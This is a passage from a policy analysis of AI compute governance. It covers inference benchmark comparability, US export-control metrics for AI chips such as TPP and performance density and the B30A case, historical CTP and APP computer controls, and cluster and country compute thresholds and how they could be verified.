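| Tokens per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 30 |

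The training figure comes from Nvidia (2026). The two Kimi K3 figures are calculated from provisional results that Nvidia (2026) published for MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark of agentic inference. At a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second using 101 kilowatts, and 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 tokens per second using 60 kilowatts. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once, and the GB300 system handled only 48. The required speed was evidently close to the GB300 system's limit, which inflates the ratio. For the last row, Nvidia used a different benchmark and a higher speed of 160 tokens per second per user.

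The choice of AI model can affect measured performance as much as the choice of hardware. By Nvidia's figures, a GB300 NVL72 has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-GPU H200 server (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is the larger model and presumably runs especially poorly on the smaller server. A trend line through such results would partly reflect which models were popular each year.

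The same machine also scores differently under different loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Vera Rubin: 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, and 804 with five. Cost varies with the speed each user receives. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a million tokens on a GB300 NVL72 running the model GLM 5.3 at $0.04 when each user receives 152 tokens per second, and at $0.18 when each receives 274.

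Software changes the result even when the hardware, model and speed stay fixed. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on the same B200s. With over a hundred simultaneous sessions, each user's tokens arrived twice as fast. The threefold gain is larger than the B200's 2.3-fold gain over the H100 in dense FP16. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (2026) reports a fourfold gain in performance per watt on the GB200 from software alone. New hardware often launches with immature software, so an early test can understate the hardware's performance, while a test of old hardware with old software can exaggerate the next generation's gain.

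Tokens per dollar is therefore the best unit for predicting what AI services will cost, provided that the forecast fixes the model and the speed per user. It is much less suitable for predicting training runs, for which the elevenfold gain in the Kimi K3 test would be several times too high. To isolate the hardware's share of a gain, a forecaster can test the old and new systems on the same day with current software. If software updates have doubled the older system's output since launch, an apparent eightfold gain over its launch performance includes only a fourfold gain from the new hardware.

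## Export controls that measure the single chip

US export controls on AI processors set their limits for a single chip, which in practice means a package, and that unit stays fixed until the government amends the rule. The limits apply to the package's arithmetic speed and to that speed per square millimetre of silicon. A manufacturer can therefore halve the speed counted under the rule by removing one of a package's two identical dies, or double it by adding a second die to a single-die package, without changing the silicon.

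### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes these controls. The main entry on its control list is 3A090, which covers GPUs, TPUs and other processors. It uses two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations. An H100, with a dense FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, therefore has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

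BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full definitions. Operations that a chip skips because they involve zeros do not count toward TPP. If a chip has different TPP values in different number formats, the highest one applies. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, the kind that advanced manufacturing processes use. It includes any circuits that the manufacturer has disabled.

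For a chip with several processing units, TPP is the sum over all of them. The same document adds up the transistors of all the dies in a "final packaged IC" (integrated circuit), so a package evidently counts as one chip however many dies it contains. Nvidia's changing definition of a GPU does not affect the calculation. The sum covers only one package. BIS (2023) explained in reply to a public comment that 3A090 depends on the performance of a single chip. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain a controlled chip, but it does not add up performance across chips either.

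The thresholds define two classes:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 is outside both classes at a performance density of 3, in the lower class (3A090.b) at 4 and in the upper class (3A090.a) at 6. Under the 2023 rule, BIS normally refuses licences to send 3A090.a data-centre chips to China. Sellers can export 3A090.b chips after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to object. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centres.

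### How the tests changed

BIS created 3A090 in October 2022 because, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the original rule controlled a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of total bandwidth to other chips, counting both directions.

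This was the only version of 3A090 to measure how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 barely met both tests, with a TPP of about 5,000 and exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which used essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and adapted its pipeline and data parallelism to make up for the lower bandwidth.

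In October 2023, BIS dropped the bandwidth test and added a performance density test, having learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. (BIS told one commenter that it had kept the bandwidth test, but the new thresholds do not include it.) A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence whatever its bandwidth, so the H800 needed one. The density test was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one.

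Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how the density test works. Its TPP of about 2,370 is just below 2,400. It has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, so its density is 2.9, just below 3.2. At the same TPP, a die smaller than about 740 square millimetres would have put the H20 in the lower class. To stay outside both classes, Nvidia had to use as much logic silicon as in an H100 for 15% of the H100's TPP. BIS later told Nvidia in a letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway.

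Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth, so the limits also miss a capability that decode needs. The H20 has 4 TB/s of bandwidth, more than the H100. In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM sold separately, but this control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor.

The next major change made it easier to sell powerful chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X is close to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, while the H200 is further below them, at 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s.

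Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Del Sozzo and colleagues add that the government collects a 25% fee on the sales.

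Later changes in 2026 mainly concerned who gets the chips and where. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is located. Lawyers regard this as a clarification more than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

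Another rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and limits the total TPP that a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

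### Half a B300

The B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly developing for China in 2025, is the clearest test of export limits based on the single chip. In August 2025, President Trump said he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) assessed the proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, using specifications and prices that news outlets had reported. The next table assumes dies of 800 square millimetres.

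| | B300 | B30A |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 1 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 4 |
| TPP | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Performance density | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 4 |
| Reported price | $53,000 | $22,500 |
| TPP per dollar | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Removing one of the B300's two dies to make the B30A halves the TPP, leaves the density the same, and slightly raises TPP per dollar. A buyer who wants the performance of one B300 can buy two B30As. The extra cost comes from the equipment around the chips.

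Adamson and colleagues estimated this cost for clusters built from eight-GPU servers. They had no prices for B300 or B30A servers, so they used the ratio of server price to chip price for older products. An H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200, and an H20 server about 13 times as much as one H20. Applying these multiples gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. The B30A server costs 55% as much, but the cluster needs twice as many of them, so its servers cost 1.1 times as much in total.

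They assumed that network costs rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, and therefore double. They again used the older chips to estimate energy use. An H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, 2.4 times as much as an H20 server. By that ratio, two B30A servers would use about 0.8 times as much energy as one B300 server. The cost shares come from Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that companies used to train leading models.

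| Cost | Share of B300 cluster cost | B30A cost relative to B300 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Network between servers | 19% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

Equal peak performance and memory bandwidth would therefore cost about 24% more, which Adamson and colleagues round to 20%. They argue that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

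The total premium is fairly sensitive to the assumptions, but none of the following changes makes the smaller chip much less attractive. If each B30A needed only half as much network capacity as a B300, the network bill would not rise and the premium would fall to 5%. Using the H200's multiple of 10 for both servers would reduce it to 6%. The energy figure is probably too low, because the H20 saves power by doing much less arithmetic than the H200, while each B30A die would run at full speed. If energy use per die were equal, the premium would be 26%.

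The estimate covers only peak performance. Some data that crosses the fast link between two dies in a B300 would have to travel over NVLink between two B30As. Adamson and colleagues expect little difference in the share of peak performance that programs achieve, because both chips have the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. That is plausible for training, which already spreads each model over many packages, but less certain for serving the largest models, because a domain of 72 B30As would have half the memory of a GB300 NVL72.

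The 2023 rule still covers the B30A. The chip's TPP is six times the 4,800 threshold, and at its density the threshold is only 1,600, which it exceeds nearly 19-fold. At the B300's density, a die would have to be smaller than 43 square millimetres to avoid control, about a nineteenth the size of the B300's actual die. Splitting a dense chip into halves or quarters therefore does not avoid the rule.

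The B30A would also have been too powerful for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in 2026, although its memory bandwidth is within the limit. But the policy does not limit density. If Nvidia disabled a third of the B30A's arithmetic units, the TPP would fall to 20,000 and the chip would meet both technical limits. Its density would still be 25, more than four times the 5.92 threshold. Unless BIS refused the licences, buyers could then combine many such chips, which the density test was meant to prevent.

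### More dies or a whole wafer

The same arithmetic works in reverse. Suppose Nvidia put several H20 dies in one package without improving them:

| H20 dies in the package | TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,370 | 2.9 | neither |
| 2 | 4,740 | 2.9 | 3A090.b |
| 3 | 7,110 | 2.9 | 3A090.a |

Three separate H20s have the same total TPP as the last package but are below every threshold. A server with eight H20s is also below every threshold, although NVLink connects them and their combined TPP is about 19,000. There is some reason to treat the package more strictly, because data moves faster between its dies than between separate packages. But the classification depends on whether the connections are inside a package or between packages, not on their speed.

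Cerebras' WSE-3 is a more extreme case. Its estimated dense peak of 15.6 petaFLOP/s in FP16 gives it a TPP of about 250,000, which is 52 times the 4,800 threshold. But its area is 46,225 square millimetres, so its performance density is only 5.4, less than a third of the H100's 19.4. If Cerebras cut the wafer into its 84 identical exposures, each would have a TPP of about 2,970 at the same density and fall under the lower class, 3A090.b. Any two in one device would have a combined TPP of about 5,940 and fall under 3A090.a.

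The low density does not help Cerebras avoid control, because density is irrelevant above a TPP of 4,800. At the WSE-3 Turbo's higher clock rate, even a single exposure would be in the upper class. The older wafer is in that class only because its exposures are left connected.

Summing over the package also makes enforcement harder, because dies can leave the factory before they are packaged. BIS warned in 2025 that a customer could order dies that seem too small to need a licence and have another company combine them into a controlled chip. BIS had earlier advised manufacturers to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds.

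Under the 2025 rule, manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic die is for a 3A090.a data-centre chip. They can rebut this by confirming that the final package will have fewer than 30 billion transistors across all its dies. The H100 has 80 billion. A manufacturer can work out an upper limit on the transistor count from the die's area and the manufacturing process, without relying on the customer's performance claims. Companies on a list of approved designers are exempt from the presumption. The November 2026 rule left other designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

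A limit on finished packages does little if the dies have already left the factory. Adamson and colleagues report that Huawei illicitly obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through 2024. At two dies per Ascend 910C, that is enough for 1.45 million packages, with a combined TPP equal to about 290,000 B300s.

### Whether rack-scale systems make the rule obsolete

A limit on each chip may seem pointless if many weaker chips can do the work of a few powerful ones. For example, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's GB200 rack in 16-bit arithmetic, although each of its chips is less than a third as fast. The B30A estimate also suggests that a cluster of half-size chips would cost only about a quarter more. Larger scale-up domains make it easier to use many small packages as one system, but BIS does not consider link speed under the current rule.

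But the cost of combining chips depends on which chips a buyer can get. Two B30As can replace a B300 cheaply because their silicon is just as dense. The density threshold excludes such chips, and what remains is much less efficient. Matching the TPP of one B300 takes about 25 H20s:

| | One B300 | 25 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Logic silicon (mm²) | 1,600 | 20,400 |
| Power, with a share of other equipment (kilowatts) | about 2 | about 13 |
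| Price of the chips | $53,000 | $250,000–325,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 100 |

The buyer would pay five to six times as much for the chips, need 13 times as much logic silicon, and also pay for a much larger network. The density test therefore still works for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, but it works poorly for decode. Two H20s match a B300's memory bandwidth for less than half the price, so they could generate text economically despite their low TPP. The 2026 policy's memory limit only partly solves this, because a buyer can add bandwidth by adding chips.

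CloudMatrix is weaker evidence against the rule than it appears. Adamson and colleagues call comparisons between CloudMatrix and a single Nvidia server misleading, because operators can connect any number of servers. Performance per dollar and the number of chips the manufacturer can make are the measures that matter. They estimate that the B30A would provide 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the Ascend 910C. Connecting chips more effectively also doesn't relieve China's shortage of HBM. Adamson and colleagues expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would fill about 716 CloudMatrix systems and equal 55,000 B300s in TPP.

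Chips are also easier to control than clusters, because officials can count packages and each package has a fixed specification when it crosses a border. A cluster can grow after the sale. One company told BIS that a Chinese computer below the supercomputer limit might later exceed it through upgrades with other suppliers' parts, which made the limit a "moving target" for exporters.

Counting still has serious gaps. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, and companies can rent computing power abroad without importing anything. Both gaps existed before rack-scale systems and would remain if every accelerator had a single die.

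The rule therefore remains useful, but its performance density threshold has held up better than its TPP threshold. If TPP is the only limit, manufacturers can stay under it by selling the same silicon in smaller packages, which is easy with multi-die products. A performance density limit is much harder to avoid, because a manufacturer has to waste silicon to lower the density. The January 2026 policy relies on TPP, the weaker measure.

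### The performance gap and the case for sales

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how far the controls hold buyers back by dividing the B300's TPP by that of the best Nvidia GPU those buyers could legally import. The ratio was 23.6 when that GPU was the H20. It fell to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule, once the government agreed to allow the H200. The ratio for TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57.

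These ratios imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, slightly less than the 60,000 of the rack version. On the higher figure, the gap with the H200 is 3.8-fold, and its causes are easy to separate:

2 (dies) × 1.5 (extra FP4 speed) × 1.26 (dense FP16 speed per die) = 3.8

A buyer of H200s can make up for the first factor by buying twice as many packages, and the second does not matter for training in 16-bit formats. The remaining difference per die is small. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, which is 8.8 times that of the H200, although its dense FP16 performance is only about 4 times as high.

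The ratio also does not measure how many chips China can buy. Adamson and colleagues estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If China bought 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the American advantage would fall to 4.0-fold if manufacturers could increase production to meet the extra demand, or 3.3-fold if they could not. If China bought 45%, the advantage would be 2.4-fold or 1.7-fold, respectively.

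Export versions use the same scarce parts as other chips. Two B30As need two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, the same as one B300. When wafers, packaging or memory are short, every two B30As sold to China mean roughly one fewer B300 for other buyers. This is presumably why the 2026 policy requires proof that sales will not reduce capacity for American customers.

Those who favour sales argue that Chinese companies will buy accelerators from someone, so refusing to sell gives Huawei customers and money for development. They say sales would let American companies keep some of that market and would slow China's progress towards making its own chips. Companies also told BIS that revenue from China helps pay for research in the United States, and that strict controls encourage foreign manufacturers to avoid American technology.

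Adamson and colleagues reply that Huawei cannot meet the demand. Estimates of its 2025 production ranged from the equivalent of 40,000 to 146,000 B300s, or 1% to 4% of American companies' output. They also expect Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips regardless of US policy. Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 in 2025, for example. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, American chips would add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei.

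That reply is convincing as long as Huawei's production stays small, but one forecast for 2026 predicted a fall to the equivalent of 62,000 B300s and another a rise to 160,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue against relying on controls over the longer term, noting that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution and the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. They expect today's restrictions to make computing power more expensive for China in the short term but doubt that the performance gap will last. They see investment in research as the better way to stay ahead.

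However, they warn that access to the H200 could help China build and deploy large models while Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. How long Huawei's output stays that small depends less on TPP thresholds than on whether China can obtain the machines and memory it needs to make its own chips. Adamson and colleagues therefore recommend tighter controls on both, including a ban on exporting the lithography machines that China still buys for its 7-nanometre dies.

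## Thresholds on clusters and total capacity

Limits on single chips do not restrict how many chips a buyer may combine. Regulators could instead count the total capacity of a cluster, an owner or a country. That total does not depend on how a manufacturer divides its silicon into packages, but regulators have to define a cluster and find out what each operator has. The US government faced both problems decades ago, when its export controls applied to whole computers.

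### Limits on whole computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how the rules narrowed to the fastest machines. Personal computers were too small, numerous and widely made to track, so the government lifted controls on the first of them in January 1985. For faster machines, the United States and Japan first agreed on a list of about ten models, then replaced it with a performance limit in 1991.

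The limit used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP combined the speeds of all the processors in a machine and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers:

weight of an operation = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, and a 32-bit operation had a weight of two-thirds.

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Use |
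|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | US–Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | same definition |
| 1996 | 7,000 | licences for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| 2000 | 28,000 | licences for all buyers in those countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | same |

The limits for 1996 and 2000 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for Congress, and the last comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The rows do not all describe the same rule, but the limit rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

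Goodman and colleagues proposed setting the limit between two bounds. Below the lower bound, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, computers were too common to control. The upper bound was the speed that important military work required, starting at about 7,000 MTOPS for weapons research and 10,000 for military operations. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997, so they recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

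### How clusters got around the limits

CTP rated one machine at a time and had no method for computers joined by an ordinary network. Goodman and colleagues called this a technicality that "avoids, but does not resolve, the underlying problem". Engineers in Russia, China and India were already combining modest processors because they could not make or import the fastest ones. In 1992, an Indian team introduced a machine that used up to 64 commercially available processors to reach 1.5 billion operations per second. A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

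By 2000, GAO considered the controls ineffective. Exports to China and Russia needed a licence above 28,000 MTOPS, but people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, comparable to the 24% premium for replacing B300s with half-size B30As. However, the clusters achieved at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines, took more labour to run, and did not suit problems that could not be split into parallel parts.

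The limits still had some effect on finished machines. In testimony on its 1998 work, GAO found that countries such as China could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. A government could therefore block the sale of a supercomputer, although the buyer could still get the parts to build a slower substitute.

GAO listed a dozen alternatives, most of which did not solve the clustering problem. One was to count processors, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. Nvidia has similarly changed how it defines a GPU. It was too late to control network equipment because factories around the world already made it. Rating each computer as if all its processor slots were full would have stopped buyers from ordering a small machine and upgrading it later, but not from linking several machines.

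### Adjusted peak performance

The United States replaced CTP in April 2006. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that operations on short numbers had become common in cheap processors and inflated CTP scores by up to a factor of two. The inflation would be greater for a modern accelerator such as the B200, whose FP4 speed would score three times as high as its FP16 speed under CTP's weights.

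The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = 0.9 × peak speed of vector processors + 0.3 × peak speed of all others

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, got the higher weight because they came closer to their peak speed in practice. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraFLOP/s (WT).

For clusters, the score depended on the network. According to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), computers joined by industry-standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand counted separately. Computers joined by a manufacturer's own high-performance network counted as one. The guide's examples use processors with identical ratings:

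| System | Processors | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 4 | 0.006 |
| Servers joined by Ethernet | any number | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3, with its own network | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cray XT3, with its own network | 4,096 | 6.4 |

A buyer could thus match the smaller Cray's peak speed with 256 ordinary servers that scored less than a hundredth of the limit. BIS had accepted that it could not control such clusters, and some in China already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

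APP is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes values for its server processors. But it is a poor measure of AI hardware. Large AI clusters connect their racks by Ethernet or InfiniBand, and the 2006 guide did not combine the performance of processors connected that way. The B300 also has a lower APP than the B200 because it is missing 64-bit circuits, although it is faster for AI.

### The 10^20 reporting line

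The first US rule on AI clusters required reports, not licences. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also known as Executive Order 14110, applied to companies and others that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

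- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so a chain of links was enough
- it had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the capacity threshold could perform that many in 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of peak. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither requirement remains in force.

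The order did not specify a number format or whether operations skipped because of zeros count. The next table shows how many racks would reach 10^20 under each reading.

| Format | GB200 NVL72 racks | Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 | 556 | 348 |
| Dense FP8 | 278 | 80 |
| Dense FP4 | 139 | 40 |
| FP4 with credit for skipped zeros | 70 | 28 |

The number of GB200 racks needed to reach the threshold varies eightfold, and the number of Vera Rubin racks twelvefold. Even the dense FP16 figure depends on the power setting. At the lower rating that Nvidia gives B200s in servers, reaching the threshold would take 618 GB200 racks instead of 556, and one rack would equal 164 H100s instead of 182.

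The words "for training AI" might have excluded FP4 in 2023, when few people trained models in it. That exclusion is less clear now that researchers have trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit arithmetic. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent definition that left out skipped zeros and raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s. The proposal still did not name a number format, and BIS never finalized it.

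Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the chip rules, would remove most of the ambiguity because it multiplies speed by bit length. A cluster that performs 10^20 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1.6 billion. Reaching that TPP takes 556 GB200 racks, whether the calculation uses FP16, FP8 or FP4. It takes only 159 Vera Rubin racks, fewer than half the number needed to reach 10^20 operations per second in dense FP16, because TPP uses a chip's highest-scoring format and Nvidia favoured short formats in Rubin. A threshold set in dense FP16 would avoid this effect but would understate what Rubin can do for customers who use FP8 or FP4.

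### Country allocations and a draft treaty

BIS did use TPP when it set limits for whole countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, aimed to keep the large clusters that train advanced models in places with a low risk of theft or misuse. It required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. BIS would normally approve sales to 18 close partners and refuse sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

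For most other countries, BIS set a cumulative "per-country allocation of 790,000,000 TPP" for 2025 through 2027, which excluded chips that had arrived before 2025. A country could get up to twice as much by giving the US government security assurances. Small buyers could also import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

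The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed a far lower threshold. Its draft treaty, which has no legal force, would have states monitor any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s.

| Line | TPP | H100s | GB200 racks | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second, at 16 bits | 1,600,000,000 | 101,000 | 556 | 159 |
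| Diffusion rule, per country | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 274 | 78 |
| Diffusion rule, per small buyer each year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Draft treaty | 253,000 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A country's three-year allocation was about half the capacity at which the executive order required a cluster to be reported. A single GB200 rack has 11 times the capacity of the treaty's 16-H100 threshold, and two Rubin packages exceed that threshold when measured by TPP. Cerebras' WSE-3 is just below it, with an estimated 15.6 petaFLOP/s in dense FP16 compared with 15.8 for 16 H100s, while the WSE-3 Turbo is well above it.

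The treaty's threshold is low because the treaty is meant to prevent dangerous training, not just to tell a government where the largest clusters are. At 40% of peak, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need about 190 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### Splitting a cluster

The order's definition covered only clusters within a single data centre. A company with two sites of 0.6 × 10^20 each would not have had to report them, although their combined capacity exceeded the threshold by 20%. Whether this matters depends on how well the two sites can train one model together.

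If the 16,000 H100s in the earlier Llama 3.1 405B example were split evenly between two sites, the sites would have to exchange 810 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients in each direction after every six-second step. A single 100 Gbit/s link would take 65 seconds, making ordinary training impractical. Twenty such links would take just over three seconds, and part of the transfer could overlap with computation. The order was unclear on whether its 100 Gbit/s applied to each link or to all links combined.

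Engineers can also exchange data less often. In methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, sites train separately for hundreds of steps before they combine results. With an exchange every 500 steps, even the single link would add only about 2% to the training time. Results may suffer as the sites' models drift apart. Evidence from small models does not settle how serious this would be at the largest scale, but a network threshold gives operators a reason to test it.

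Other definitions do not use the network test. Since October 2022, BIS's export rules have defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 racks. Denser systems are more likely to meet this definition, so an operator could avoid it by spreading the machines out. The diffusion rule's exception for small buyers instead counted everything that one ultimate parent company received, from all exporters and through all intermediaries. How the machines are housed or connected does not affect that total, but a group of companies that appear unrelated could still divide their purchases.

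A threshold based on ownership misses rented capacity. A developer could rent 0.4 × 10^20 from each of three cloud companies and train one model on all of it without owning a chip. Conversely, a cloud company might report a huge cluster that thousands of customers use for small jobs. Counting rented capacity toward the customer's total would solve the first problem, but a national total would then have to avoid counting the same chips twice. The diffusion rule required buyers in the partner countries to agree not to rent out their chips to companies based elsewhere for training the most advanced models. BIS's November 2026 rule goes further by capping remote access for Chinese companies.

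An operator can also stay below a capacity threshold and train for longer. A cluster with a fifth of the capacity set by the order's threshold, running at 40% of peak, would need about five months to perform 10^26 operations. Laws that count the operations used to train a model prevent this and do not need to define a cluster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. However, regulators depend on developers to report the number of operations, whereas a large data centre is visible before training begins.

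### Updating the line

As chips get faster, a fixed threshold covers installations with fewer of them. In dense FP16, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 101,000 H100s or 25,000 Rubin GPUs. In each chip's headline format, the number of chips needed falls from about 25,000 to 2,000. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable, as they raised the MTOPS limits.

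For AI, there is also an argument for lowering the threshold, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. A cluster of constant size therefore becomes more capable each year. In terms of the two bounds from 1995, cheaper hardware raises the level that governments can practically control, and better methods lower the level at which harm becomes possible. If the level for harm falls below the level for control, no threshold satisfies both bounds, and annual reviews cannot fix this. The draft treaty sets its threshold by risk, so it would have to make small clusters controllable by tracking the chips.

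A rule can separate real growth from changes in how vendors count performance by setting its threshold in TPP or dense FP16. Such a threshold needs no revision when Nvidia renames its racks or changes how it counts operations skipped because of zeros. The executive order told the Commerce Department to update its definition regularly, which is easier than amending a law but gives companies less certainty about what they may build.

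### Checking what an operator has

Power use is a reasonable check on very large clusters. By Meta's power budget, 556 GB200 racks draw about 54 megawatts, which requires a substation and large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But other data centres look similar, and the amount of computing per megawatt varies widely with the hardware. In dense FP16, 54 megawatts can support about 0.5 × 10^20 operations per second on H100s, 1.0 × 10^20 on GB200s or 0.3 × 10^20 on Huawei's CloudMatrix systems.

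The check also weakens if the threshold refers to FP4, because 28 Vera Rubin racks draw only about 6 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Power draw and satellite images are useless for detecting clusters at the treaty's threshold, because Meta fits 16 H100s into one air-cooled rack that draws less than 18 kilowatts.

Sales records can track chips at any scale because few companies make the most powerful ones. They show who bought a chip but not where it is now. If the estimated 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 had all been H100s, their combined capacity would have been 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second, enough for one reportable cluster with many chips left over.

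Chips that report their own location would help, but the idea has long-known problems. Officials told GAO in 2000 that tagging and remote monitoring needed the user's cooperation, that users could tamper with unsupervised devices, and that the data would not show what a computer was working on. Inspectors could instead compare several kinds of evidence. For example, if a declared site draws twice as much power as its recorded chips could use, either the records or the declaration must be wrong.

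### Using chip and cluster rules together

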